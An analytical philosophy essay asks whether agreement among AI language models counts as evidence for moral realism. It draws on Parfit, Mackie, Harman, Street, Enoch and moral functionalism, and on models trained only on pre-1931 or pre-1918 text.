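In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit predicts that nearly all of us would have similar normative beliefs if we knew the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He thought that deep disagreement under those conditions would cast doubt on our ability to recognise moral truths. But existing models learn from writers who were biased, misinformed or both, so agreement between models is not agreement under ideal conditions. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* raises a further problem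 for realists who rely on reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments until they fit together. If the method would lead people to agree only in ideal conditions, it doesn't give actual people the access to moral facts that these realists want them to have.

In a 2016 article on the empirical case for moral realism, Michael Huemer argued that many societies have moved in the same broadly liberal direction over the past few centuries, turning against slavery, judicial torture and the subjection of women. Biases that differ between cultures would be expected to pull societies in different directions, so Huemer thinks the common direction is best explained by people gradually recognising moral truths. Today's models can't provide independent evidence of this trend, because most of their training text was written after these changes. Models trained only on older writing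 would be more informative, especially if their outputs condemned practices that most of their sources accepted.

David Enoch's moral realism doesn't depend on convergence. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, he takes realism to be only the view that there are some perfectly objective, irreducibly normative truths, which is compatible with a great deal of disagreement. His main argument for such truths, developed elsewhere, is that we can't do without them when we deliberate about what to do. On this argument, they need not explain anything that happens in the world. So even if he accepted that shared text fully explains why models converge, he could remain just as confident in realism.

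Convergence would thus favour Boyd's or Railton's realism over Enoch's, and some forms of realism over some forms of anti-realism. A reader who thinks Enoch's realism is the most plausible kind should expect agreement among models to have little effect on the case for realism.

### If disagreement counts against realism

Philosophers have used moral disagreement against moral realism much more often than they have used agreement for it. J. L. Mackie's argument from disagreement, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), begins with the variation in moral codes between societies and periods. Mackie thought people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, rather than living monogamously because they have recognised its value. Different ways of life would then explain the variation better than the idea that everyone perceives the same moral facts but most people perceive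 them inaccurately.

Someone who accepts this argument must count agreement as evidence for realism, at least if agreement and disagreement are the only possibilities. Their probabilities then add up to 1, so if realism makes disagreement less likely, it makes agreement more likely by the same amount. But one finding can be much stronger evidence than the other. Suppose widespread disagreement is 90% likely if realism is true and 99% likely if it is false. Finding disagreement would lower the odds of realism by only about 9%. Agreement would be 10% likely if realism is true and 1% likely if it is false, so finding it would multiply the odds by ten.

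This doesn't commit Mackie's followers to much about AI, because agreement among models is compatible with disagreement among people. Two models trained on the same debate about abortion can encode the opposing positions in the same way while the people in the debate remain just as divided. To challenge Mackie's argument, models would have to agree on who is right, and for reasons that would also persuade people with different ways of life.

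Realists also have a consistency problem, because they often explain disagreement by saying that moral facts are hard to discover and that self-interest distorts our judgment. The harder the facts are to discover, the less reason there is to expect different learners to find them, which lowers P(C | R). Sauer (2019) reverses Mackie's argument in *The Argument from Agreement*. Sauer argues that if moral facts were mind-independent, we should expect a lot of moral disagreement, that there is not much, and that this counts against realism. If Sauer is right that realism predicts disagreement, convergence among models would also be evidence against realism.

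According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, philosophers have invoked moral disagreement in support of realism as well as against it. One argument for realism is that people who apply "right" to different acts still seem to contradict each other, which suggests that they are talking about the same thing.

### From AI models to moral facts

Few people have explicitly drawn the inference from AI models to moral realism, and the closest examples come mainly from online forums. In May 2024, a writer for the AI magazine The Gradient advised readers to look closely at the methods in the paper by Huh and colleagues before trying to settle whether moral realism is true by studying what models do. The writer noted that people choose the datasets and tasks based on what they find useful, so the "representation of reality" might be a projection of human concerns.

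davidad (David Dalrymple), who directed an AI safety programme at the British research agency ARIA, comes closest to endorsing this argument. In a 2026 exchange in *Dialogue*, he and Alfour discussed whether goodness is a "natural abstraction", a concept that many different minds would arrive at because it captures real structure. He thinks the best language models came to grasp the concept of goodness sometime between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and are no longer just mirroring human values.

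davidad puts the argument in terms of likelihoods. These observations are "vastly more likely", in davidad's view, if being superhuman in every cognitive domain brings superhuman morality with it than if strategic and moral abilities can easily come apart. That comparison concerns how intelligence relates to morality. An anti-realist could accept it, since a very intelligent system might become excellent at applying human moral standards even if no moral facts stand behind them.

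The evidence is also hard for anyone else to assess. davidad became more confident largely by talking to models, believes question-and-answer tests don't capture the concept at all, and grants that being persuaded this way should make some people suspicious. In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, a forum thread about the exchange, Vendrov argues that either the models have misled an experienced safety researcher, or davidad is right and the technical problem of aligning AI is basically solved. One commenter suspects that the models have simply learned a dominant culture's idea of good, or that of their users or developers.

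Gabriel Alfour doubts that any human or machine has discovered a natural moral concept. Alfour argues in the *Dialogue* that a model can learn our understanding of good more easily than it can learn what is good. davidad compares a natural moral concept to integration in mathematics, which is simple to grasp but takes many seemingly unrelated tricks to carry out. Alfour answers that if morality were like that, there would be an agreed definition, standard methods, and classes of moral problems that people had permanently solved. davidad replies that mathematicians could calculate some areas and volumes centuries before they defined the integral, and that rights to life and property and the rule of law may be comparable early successes. Alfour thinks these have too many exceptions to show real understanding.

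davidad comes closer to realism in a second exchange, the interview with Vals titled *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*. davidad predicts that independent minds would come to value compassion and non-coercion, but not "one man, one vote" or incense offerings, and calls the point they converge on mind-independent. But on this theory, a way of life is ethical because the largest coalition of minds across many universes would choose to simulate and embody it. Ethics then depends on what minds choose, though not on what any particular mind thinks, so the theory looks more like constructivism than robust realism.

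davidad also considers it crucial that language models absorb human literature before developers train them to pursue goals, and contrasts them with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself and acquired no morality along the way. AlphaZero is weak evidence against moral convergence, because nothing in a board game requires moral concepts. But if models need human writing to find the good, the models that agree about it are not the very different learners that premise 1 describes.

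Two forum posts propose tests that come closer to that premise. *Convergence of Human and AI Values* suggests checking whether AI systems' values converge as their reasoning improves, and *A Testable Approach to AI Value Alignment* asks whether they would converge even without moral information in the training data. Convergence without that information would be much harder to explain by copying. But removing it would take more than deleting works of ethics, because novels, court reports and family letters are also full of praise and blame.

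## The case that converging models describe human moral practice

Every large language model so far has learned from text full of praise and blame. A model could predict all of that text and still have learned only what people call wrong, which may differ from what is wrong. Similarly, an anthropologist can learn a society's purity rules well enough to predict whom it will shun without believing that anyone is impure. On this view, converging models have captured something real, namely moral practice, which is what people in fact say, feel, praise, blame and enforce. A moral realist can accept this, because realism allows that people's moral judgments can be mistaken.

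### Acts and reactions in the same table

In Huh and colleagues' derivation, the learned kernel records how often events occur together. The events behind a moral sentence include an act, somebody's judgment of the act, and that person's decision to write about it, and the kernel mixes them all. In a footnote, Huh and colleagues also mention a reading on which the pattern among observations is itself the Platonic reality, with no true state of the world behind it.

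Suppose a slaveholding society leaves behind 1,000 short passages, and 200 of them contain words of condemnation such as "wicked" or "a crime". The last column uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), the derivation's measure of co-occurrence.

| Practice | Passages that mention it | Of these, passages with condemnation | Number expected by chance | PMI with condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1.4 |
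| Helping a slave escape | 20 | 16 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Owning slaves | 100 | 2 | 20 | −2.3 |

If two models of different design perfectly learned the moral views in a slaveholding society's writing, both would place helping a slave escape as close to condemnation as theft, and owning slaves far from it. Their kernels would match even after correcting for chance. If slavery is wrong, both models have these practices the wrong way round, and comparing the models would not reveal the error.

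As in Harman's challenge, the same passages would produce the same kernels in a world without moral facts. A reply like Sturgeon's, that the wrongness of slavery influences what people write, may be right about some societies. In this society, any such influence produced only two condemnations in a hundred passages.

### Wrong, or called wrong?

Fodor's disjunction problem is about whether a state represents only dogs or also horses in bad light. A related problem is explaining why a brain state represents the dog and not the image that light from the dog forms on the retina before anything happens in the brain. For moral concepts the causal chain is longer, and might run from a cruel act to an onlooker's disapproval, then to the onlooker's sentence, then to the word "cruel" in a training file. A state inside a model could correlate with every link.

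In their July 2026 paper, Landau and Keren argue that kernel comparisons cannot determine which link a state represents, because two models can share the ambiguity. They do not dispute the modest claim that models converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their data, only the further claim that models are recovering the structure of reality. They also cite the finding that similarity scores rise by chance in larger models, but this supports their case less than they suggest. That finding concerns similarity between two models, not the relation between a state and what it represents, so the disjunction problem would remain even if chance did not affect the scores.

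Teleosemantic theories tie what a state represents to its function. Ruth Millikan's version derives functions from evolutionary history, which language models lack. In Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a living person. On a theory like Millikan's, the duplicate's brain states represent nothing, because evolution did not shape them. Nicholas Shea's more permissive theory allows states to gain functions through learning and feedback, so a trained model's states can represent things.

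If Shea is right, the relevant feedback in a language model's basic training is prediction error. In the earlier example of the slaveholding society, a state that made "wicked" more likely after a description of a slave auction would usually have worsened the model's predictions, so training would have weakened it, but training would have strengthened a state that made "wicked" more likely after a description of someone hiding a runaway. The surviving state's function is to track what that society's writers condemn, and it would be worse at this if it tracked wrongness instead.

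This argument also seems to imply that a model trained on newspapers would represent only what people call rain, and not rain itself. But newspapers also report the effects of rain, such as flooded roads and cancelled matches, and a model can predict the text better by connecting them. Wrongness would likewise need to have effects that show up in text and do not depend on anyone's moral opinion. Suffering has such effects. For example, a slave owner's notice about a runaway may describe scars without expressing disapproval. A naturalist who identifies wrongness with something like avoidable suffering can therefore say that the models do represent wrongness, though perhaps not by the state that they connect with the word "wrong".

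### Hare's inverted commas

People can use moral words without making a moral judgment. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare pointed out that someone who says you ought to visit certain people may mean only that a certain social set expects it. Hare called this an "inverted-commas" use, because the speaker could put quotation marks around "ought". He thought the word ordinarily prescribes, so that anyone who sincerely accepts "I ought to do it" accepts an instruction to do it.

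A model trained only to predict text fits the first description well. It can continue a planter's letter or an abolitionist's sermon, using "wrong" for what that writer would condemn. Chat models are harder to classify because developers train them further. A chat model may both describe an act as wrong and refuse to help with it, which looks more like accepting a prescription.

But this does not bring the realist much closer to moral facts. A model can adopt a bad standard and act on it consistently. Hare did not think that people ordinarily use "ought" to report moral facts, so a model that passed his test would have shown commitment to a standard rather than knowledge of moral facts.

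### Models trained on old text

If models learn moral practice, changing the practice in the training text should change their moral outputs. Several groups can now test this because they have trained language models only on historical writing. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) write in *Introducing talkie* that such models are appealing partly because modern models are all closely related, having learned directly or indirectly from the web. Their model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. They warn that it reflects the values of those texts.

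Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) made the most direct moral comparison in *Time Machine Experiments*, a study of whether conversations with Talkie change people's picture of the past. They turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman who takes a job although her husband can support the household. Talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern model, gave opposing answers to ten of them. In Talkie's completions, spanking a misbehaving child was justifiable "because it prevents him from doing worse", and marriage between people of different races was unsuccessful because racial differences were hostile to harmony.

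Ten out of twelve overstates the general difference, since Yakura and colleagues chose contested topics, some of them because public opinion had moved a long way. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so they made it choose between two sides. To check Talkie, they compared its verdicts with early Gallup polls. It matched the majority on five of the eight Gallup questions, but all those polls date from after Talkie's training text. They caution that Talkie's answers do not establish what people of the period believed.

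A smaller Polish project comes closer to the slavery example, because two models were given the same morally charged prompt. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", the models with 107 million and 349 million parameters both produced antisemitic newspaper columns. The smaller model's column featured a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger model's column imitated a demographic study, with invented figures that contradicted each other within three lines. The evidence is limited to one prompt, which names the topic, and the larger model produced a birth notice when given a neutral opening. But both models reproduced a prejudice found in their sources, so their agreement is not evidence that the prejudice is true.

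Two other projects help show how hard it is to isolate a period. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) reports that its Ranke-4B models, trained only on text from before fixed dates, reproduce a period's normative judgments more reliably than prompted modern models do. It also repeats a warning that such models inherit the gaps in what archives kept and libraries digitised. This matters for slavery because slaveholders left far more writing than the people they enslaved. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained mostly on books from Harvard's libraries. To keep modern attitudes out during instruction training, the team allowed only responses made from the words of an old source passage and a short list of function words.

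Talkie had no such protection. Claude, a modern model, rated its answers during later training, and some text from after 1930 got into its data, so it has some information about the United Nations. Its answers can also reflect a time decades before 1930. According to the essay *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, it sometimes names Buchanan as the president and Lincoln as his expected successor. A given moral verdict from Talkie might therefore reflect the 1850s as much as the 1920s.

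The results fit the practice view, but they hardly count against realism, because a realist would also expect models to repeat the errors of the people who wrote their training text. They do weaken the argument that relies on agreement among today's models, since that agreement may last only as long as the models share a source.

Two models can also have similar moral concepts yet reach opposite verdicts. They might arrange cruelty, harm and duty in the same way and differ only about which acts are harmful. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of Talkie with the same architecture, using web text instead of old text. Comparing the two models' kernels on moral sentences would help show whether models trained on text from different centuries arrange moral concepts in the same way.

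### Could practice lead to the facts?

The argument so far separates moral practice from moral fact. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit think practice fixes what moral words refer to. If they are right, modelling practice well may be a way to find the moral facts.

In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) set out and defend their theory, which starts from "folk morality", the network of beliefs that people use in moral thinking. Its input clauses connect ordinary descriptions to moral ones, as in "killing is typically wrong". Internal role clauses connect moral terms to one another; for example, many people think that the best available act is always permissible. Output clauses connect moral belief to behaviour; for example, people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

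Write all of this as one long sentence T(M₁, …, Mₙ), where the Ms are the moral terms. Then replace each moral term with a variable. The definition of "right" is

*y* is right if and only if there are properties x₁, …, xₙ such that T(x₁, …, xₙ) is true and *y* has xᵢ,

where xᵢ takes the place of "rightness". The right-hand side contains no moral words. It works like a detective's description of "whoever had the key, left at nine and wrote the letter", which picks out a person by a role before anyone has a name.

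This theory suits the Platonic hypothesis rather well, because a kernel records relations between items and, on this theory, relations largely determine what moral words mean. Text also links moral words to non-moral descriptions, which a table of similarities does not. A model that captured the whole pattern might therefore have the description that picks out rightness, but it could still fail to identify the property that fits that description.

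The theory also does not make slavery permissible wherever people accept it. Elliott and Isserow explain in *Moral Kombat* that "obligatory" does not simply refer to whatever acts people label obligatory. The label is one part of a larger role, and a property can fill that role well enough even if some common beliefs about it are false. Jackson and Pettit also distinguish existing folk morality from "mature" folk morality, which is what remains after people remove inconsistencies and attitudes that they rightly come to reject. The slaveholding society presumably also believed that inflicting suffering is bad. If its acceptance of slavery could not survive reflection on such beliefs, then slavery was wrong in the slaveholders' own sense of the word, and the two models would have converged on a mistake that the society had the means to correct.

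Much depends on whether there is one mature morality to find. Jackson and Pettit are hopeful, partly because philosophers who publish moral arguments seem to expect to persuade people. But they concede that reflection might end in several consistent theories that only partly overlap. Even a single theory would not guarantee realism, because something must actually fill the role it describes. Perhaps nothing would if the role required that anyone who believes an act is right also wants someone to do it. Jackson and Pettit would rather relax such a requirement, much as physicists kept the word "atom" after learning to split atoms. They add that moral language is too useful for its categories to be empty. Its usefulness is suggestive but not conclusive, because the aether was also useful to physicists for decades and does not exist.

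If something does fill the role, it could satisfy a robust realist. Suppose the property of producing the most happiness fills it. Human practice would then have settled that "right" refers to this property, but whether an act has the property would not depend on anyone's opinion.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment against theories of this kind. Their first target was Boyd's version of naturalism, which holds that moral words refer to whatever causally regulates their use. On this view, as the blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) illustrates, "right" refers to producing the most happiness if that is what regulates our praise.

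Horgan and Timmons imagine a planet much like ours, where people use "right" to guide conduct and settle disputes, but where conformity to certain duties regulates their use of the word. On Boyd's theory, their "right" refers to a different property than ours does. If the lakes on another planet held a different liquid that its inhabitants called "water", we would accept that their word meant something else. But Horgan and Timmons think that in the case of "right", we would take the inhabitants to disagree with us about ethics.

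They later used the same argument against Jackson's theory. In Elliott and Isserow's version, one speaker says that giving to charity is obligatory and a speaker from the other world denies it. Each is correct according to the folk theory of their own world. If those theories fix what the speakers mean, both statements can be true and don't contradict each other. Yet the speakers seem to disagree. This impression depends on the two worlds having similar practices. If the other world's "obligatory" acts all involved going to the gym, we would assume the word was about exercise.

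Suppose someone trains one model on our writing and another on the twin planet's. Because the two practices are so similar, the kernels might match almost perfectly, differing only on a few acts. If practice determines what moral words refer to, the models could represent two different properties despite the match. If instead both planets are talking about one property, as Horgan and Timmons's intuition suggests, something besides their differing practices must determine which property it is, and a good model of practice may miss it. Either way, a high similarity score is not enough for the functionalist to infer one set of moral facts from converging models.

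Talkie makes the case less fanciful. If "good" plays a different enough role in pre-1931 writing, then Talkie's and GPT-5.5's answers about married women's work do not conflict, which is hard to believe. A functionalist can reply that both bodies of writing would lead to the same mature morality, but that again raises the question of whether there is only one.

Another answer, from Jackson and Pettit, is that every theory of moral language must allow that two speakers might mean different things by "right", and that only investigation can tell us whether they do. Elliott and Isserow deny that disagreement requires shared meanings. On their account it depends on the speakers' attitudes, so someone who is for a duty to give to charity and someone who is against it can disagree whatever their words refer to. This is a good defence of the idea that the speakers disagree, but it does not support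 the inference from models, because each speaker may still be right about a different property.

### Relativism and the reasons people give

A relativist can accept that outcome. If "wrong" means wrong by the standards of some society, moral facts are partly facts about practice, and a model that has learned the practice has learned at least some of them. Robinson's *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan* uses a discussion of Jackson's theory to promote a view of roughly this kind.

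In its simplest form, relativism implies that the two models trained on slaveholders' writing were correct about slavery in that society, and that an abolitionist living there was mistaken. A relativist can avoid this by appealing to the standards the society would hold after correcting its errors, which brings the view close to mature folk morality. But on either version, moral facts depend on what people think or would think, so the models have not found the facts that robust realists believe in.

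A more promising reply for the realist is that moral practice includes criticism of that practice. Slaveholding societies left sermons, petitions and debates in which people attacked slavery, often by appealing to principles their opponents claimed to share. A model that predicts these texts well has to encode what counts as an objection and which replies look evasive, as well as who condemned what. Even Talkie's verdicts come with checkable reasons. For example, its defence of spanking rests on a claim about what spanking prevents. If that claim is false, the verdict is unsupported by the answer's own standard.

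To test how far such corrections go, researchers could train a model on writing from before a practice lost public support, give it accurate information about the practice's effects, and see whether its verdicts change. Levine and colleagues have already measured the probability Talkie assigns to later historical events. Researchers could use the same method to compare actual moral reforms with invented ones in the opposite direction.

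If the real reforms were less surprising, that would suggest that earlier writing already contained some of the reasons for them, but it would not show that those reasons were good. Defenders of slavery also persuaded many readers, with arguments from scripture and supposed racial science. A model that learned only which arguments persuade people would have learned those too, and would need some other standard to tell a correction from a new mistake.

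## The case that moral convergence can be explained without moral facts

If models trained separately on the writings of societies that never met still encoded cruelty, fairness and betrayal in similar ways, copying between the societies could explain little of the similarity. An anti-realist can answer that people's shared evolutionary ancestry and the similar problems they face in living together are enough to explain it.

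### The cat and the proton

The anti-realist's answer builds on a challenge from Harman (1977), who compares two judgments made on sight in *Ethics and observation*. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else turns a corner, sees children pour petrol over a cat and set it alight, and immediately thinks that this is wrong. Both judgments rely on ideas the observers already hold. But a good explanation of the physicist's judgment includes the proton that caused the trail. What the children did and the onlooker's moral sensibility explain the other judgment, and it seems to make no difference whether the act really was wrong.

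Harman grants that a moral principle may explain why burning the cat is wrong, but it does not explain why the onlooker thinks so. The onlooker's thought would be evidence for the principle only if the principle helped explain why the onlooker had it. Harman says that even if the children burn the cat because it is wrong, they are probably moved by their belief that it is wrong.

Sturgeon replies with a counterfactual test, which MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) quotes in its notes on the debate. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would still have held had the assumption been false. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021) applies this test to the cat example. Had the act not been cruel, it would not have been wrong, and the onlooker would not have condemned it. By Sturgeon's test, the wrongness is therefore relevant to explaining the onlooker's condemnation.

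The test may be too easy to pass, though. Suppose a porter hurts his back lifting a 30-kilo parcel, and the post office accepts nothing over 25 kilos. If the parcel had been within the limit, it would have been lighter, and his back would have been fine. But the weight caused the injury, and the limit had no part in it. Harman can likewise say that the cruelty is the whole explanation and that calling it wrong adds nothing.

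A naturalist can answer that wrongness is something like the cruelty, and so corresponds to the weight and not to the limit. Harman takes this option seriously. The average American never causes anything, but there are still facts about the average American because we can define them in terms of facts about actual Americans. Harman objects that nobody has an equally precise definition of moral facts. Later in the same book he defends a naturalist view himself, so his challenge is not an argument against all moral realism.

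Harman traces one person's judgment to that person's sensibility, but explaining convergence also requires an account of why people in isolated societies would have similar sensibilities.

### Selection without truth

Natural selection could explain moral convergence without moral facts. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) lists judgments that people make in very different cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we have reason to help those who have helped us. The opposite judgments are conceivable, but a creature that took kinship as a reason to attack would leave few descendants.

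Street argues that natural selection shaped simple tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's sense that a favour calls for a favour in return, rather than complete moral judgments. These tendencies then influenced the judgments people formed through language, culture and reflection. Had we evolved more like lions, males might often feel that the situation called for killing another male's offspring, and the moral views we reached on reflection would presumably be different too. Street stresses that the argument depends on the evolutionary story being roughly right.

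If selection influenced our moral judgments, realists have to say how selection relates to the moral truths they believe in. If there is no relation, forming moral beliefs is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, and arriving would be remarkable luck. Street doubts that reflection could correct our moral judgments, because we can only test them against other moral judgments, which selection also influenced.

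Realists can instead say that selection favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and argues that, as a scientific hypothesis, it is worse than the adaptive link account. On the adaptive link account, the judgment that we should return favours works somewhat like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. It links a situation to a response that helped our ancestors reproduce, and it would have done so whether or not it was true. This account doesn't assume any moral truths, and it can also explain judgments that many of us now reject, such as that outsiders matter less. Realists can hardly explain that judgment by saying that people recognised a moral truth.

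Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. If so, moral realists can escape Street's dilemma, which depends on tracking being untenable. But the argument from convergence also requires moral facts to explain the agreement better than selection does.

Realists have a stronger case with judgments that selection would not obviously favour. In a 2012 paper, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution explains our partiality toward kin much better than it explains the principle that everyone's good matters equally. If isolated societies converged on that principle, the adaptive link account would be at least incomplete. Street can reply that people reach the principle by applying some of their evolved attitudes, such as sympathy, more consistently than they apply others.

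Street adds that the dilemma arises for any cause that has extensively influenced moral judgments, not just evolution, as long as science has a better explanation of the cause's effects than that it tracked the truth. Training on human text clearly has an extensive influence on a language model's moral concepts. The second condition is also met if predicting what people write explains those concepts well enough without moral facts.

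### Enoch's third factor

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists must explain why our moral beliefs match moral truths that have no effect on us. He explains the match by a third factor related to both. If survival is at least somewhat good, then many of the things our ancestors valued really were good, because natural selection led them to value whatever helped them survive. Their beliefs would then match the moral truths although neither influenced the other.

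Street answers that this explanation starts from a moral judgment, that survival is good, which selection would have given us even if it were false. In a later paper, "Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Rethink It", she compares the realist to someone who is convinced they won a lottery only because they bought a ticket. Realists can reply that every faculty has this problem, since we also rely on eyesight when we check whether our eyes are reliable. Street thinks the cases differ because we have to mention actual fires and predators to explain why it was useful for our ancestors to believe in them, but we can explain why our ancestors valued survival without assuming that survival is good.

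How lucky we would have to be for our moral judgments to be true depends on which other judgments we could have ended up with. Hopster (2019) argues that Street's challenge depends on which of these alternatives we consider, and that it can succeed against particular versions of realism but not against realism in general. The choice of alternatives also affects what we can infer from convergence among models. The agreement between two models trained on human writing is striking if the alternatives include every conceivable morality, even one that condemns wearing purple, but it may be unremarkable if they include only the moralities that human societies have actually had.

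Pain might seem a safer starting point for the realist than survival, since it is hard to believe that pain is bad only because we think it is. Street asks what the realist means by pain. If it is just a type of sensation, we could have evolved to enjoy it, and selection explains why we don't. If it is by definition a sensation the sufferer dislikes, its badness depends partly on an attitude. Many realists would accept this. They hold that agony is bad whatever anyone judges about it, but they can agree that disliking it is part of what makes it agony.

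Even if Enoch's reply succeeds, it does not support the argument from convergence. It explains how our moral beliefs could be reliable if survival is good. But on his explanation, selection would have produced the same beliefs even if survival had no value, so finding that people or models share them is not evidence that survival is good.

Kahane (2011) points out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that such arguments presuppose an objectivist view of value. The fact that a moral belief came from natural selection undermines it only if the belief was supposed to match something independent of us. Expressivists can accept the whole evolutionary explanation without giving up any of their moral views.

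### Why helping can pay

People can come to share moral rules through selection or by learning from experience. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues hold that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. Suppose two farmers can help each other with the harvest each year. Each number is the value of an outcome to the farmer in the left-hand column.

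| | The other farmer helps | The other farmer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps** | 3 | 0 |
| **Refuses** | 5 | 1 |

If they meet only once, each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Now suppose that after every harvest there is a probability *w* that they will meet again, and that one farmer follows the rule "help until the other refuses, then never help again". If the other farmer always helps, his expected total is

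3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*).

If he refuses from the start, he gets 5 once and 1 every time after that, for an expected total of 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*). Helping is at least as good whenever *w* is 1/2 or more. At *w* = 0.9, he can expect 30 from helping and 14 from refusing. At *w* = 0.2, he can expect 3.75 from helping and 5.25 from refusing.

Any learner that seeks a high total payoff and repeatedly plays this game with a partner who follows that rule has a reason to help when *w* is high. The payoffs could therefore lead two societies, or two programs that had never processed human language, to something like reciprocity.

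In "Is It Good to Cooperate?" (2019), Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked for such solutions in ethnographic records from 60 societies. They searched for moral judgments about seven types of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting property. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The study is good evidence that these behaviours are widely admired, but because the researchers searched only for cooperative behaviours, they could not find moral rules that have little to do with cooperation, such as food taboos. The study also does not show that societies agree on what to do when loyalty conflicts with fairness.

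The game does not guarantee agreement either. If both farmers always refuse, each can expect 10 at *w* = 0.9. A farmer who tried the reciprocal rule against a partner who always refused would get only 9. Permanent refusal is therefore stable too, and the pattern a society settles into may depend on where it starts.

Not all solutions to cooperation problems are good. Firms in a price-fixing cartel can keep prices high by following the same rule, each holding its price until another undercuts it. Slaveholders who returned one another's runaways also solved a cooperation problem, at the expense of the enslaved people, whose interests were not included in the payoffs.

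So learners would have converged on a fact about cooperation, namely which strategies are stable under which conditions. Everyone can accept that fact. A naturalist such as Boyd, who counts cooperation among the human goods that support one another, can say that the fact is part of what moral goodness consists in. A non-naturalist will say that it leaves open whether we ought to cooperate. An error theorist can say that it explains why people find it useful to believe in obligations that don't exist.

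### Agreeing in attitude

Expressivists hold that two people who agree that slavery is wrong share an attitude, much as two people can agree on a plan, and need not have noticed any moral fact. Street quotes Blackburn's claim that an evaluative attitude works to "mediate the move from features of a situation to a reaction", which is close to the adaptive link account. Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), gives a reason to expect such attitudes to converge. Our ancestors did better when they could coordinate, and talking about what to do and how to feel helped them reach a consensus. If Gibbard is right, models trained on records of such conversations should pick up the shared attitudes, or at least a description of them.

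Constructivists disagree about how much agreement moral truths should produce. On the view Street uses as an example, what a person has reason to do depends on which of their evaluative judgments would survive scrutiny in light of their other evaluative judgments. People can still make mistakes, since someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if that judgment would not survive this scrutiny. Natural selection gave people similar starting attitudes, so the evaluative truths that hold for them overlap. Intelligent creatures with very different starting attitudes could reason perfectly and still reach different truths.

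Korsgaard expects more agreement. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity, meaning their capacity to choose ends on reflection, and that this commits them to valuing it in everyone else. But her argument is about agents who must decide what to do. A network trained only to predict text does not have to decide this, so agreement between two such networks would not be evidence for or against her theory.

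### Facts that leave no trace

Most non-naturalists think moral facts have no effects. Street points out that a creature can't run into such facts or be eaten by them, which makes it hard to see how recognising them could have helped our ancestors. The problem is more direct for models, because everything a model learns comes from its data and training, and a fact without effects changes neither.

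Let N be the complete natural history of the world, including every text that anyone wrote and every step of a model's training. N already settles whether the models converge. If C is convergence, then

P(C | N and there are non-natural moral facts) = P(C | N and there are none).

Convergence could be evidence for non-natural moral facts only if those facts made its natural causes more likely, and we have no reason to expect that of facts without effects. A non-naturalist may object that moral facts follow necessarily from natural ones, so the same natural causes could not exist without the moral facts. But we don't know in advance that non-natural moral facts exist, and convergence was supposed to help us decide whether they do.

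This does not refute non-naturalism, as a comparison with mathematics shows. Two civilisations that never met would probably both discover that 5 + 7 = 12. Hardly anyone thinks the number 12 caused them to, yet few people doubt arithmetic for that reason. Harman argues that the two cases differ because physicists use mathematics to explain observations, so the observations indirectly support the mathematics, whereas nobody seems to need a purely moral assumption to explain an observation.

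In a 2012 article, Justin Clarke-Doane argued that realists about morality and realists about mathematics face much the same evolutionary challenge. Suppose two lions enter a cave and someone who can't add thinks it safe to go in. That person is in danger because there is a lion in the cave and another lion besides, which we can state without mentioning numbers. Selection would therefore favour believing that 1 + 1 = 2 even if numbers did not exist. If Clarke-Doane is right, this challenge leaves moral non-naturalists no worse off than realists about mathematics. But the comparison doesn't support the argument from convergence, because agreement about sums would not be evidence that numbers exist as objects either.

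The comparison with mathematics also fails for practical decisions. Mathematicians can accept both Euclidean geometry and geometries that contradict it, because each correctly describes a different structure. But someone deciding whether to break a promise can't settle the matter by noting that one consistent moral code permits it and another forbids it. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, goes further and argues that even knowing mind-independent truths about what we ought to do would not settle what to do. On this view, even if models had found the moral facts, we would still have to decide how to act.

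### Results that would surprise each view

The views differ less over whether convergence will happen than over which learners should converge.

| View | What it implies about convergence | What it would struggle to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism like Boyd's | Predicts it among learners with good evidence about what helps and harms people | Well-informed learners settle on unrelated ideas of goodness |
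| Non-naturalist realism | Allows it | Careful reasoners disagree about nearly everything, which would cast doubt on our access to the facts |
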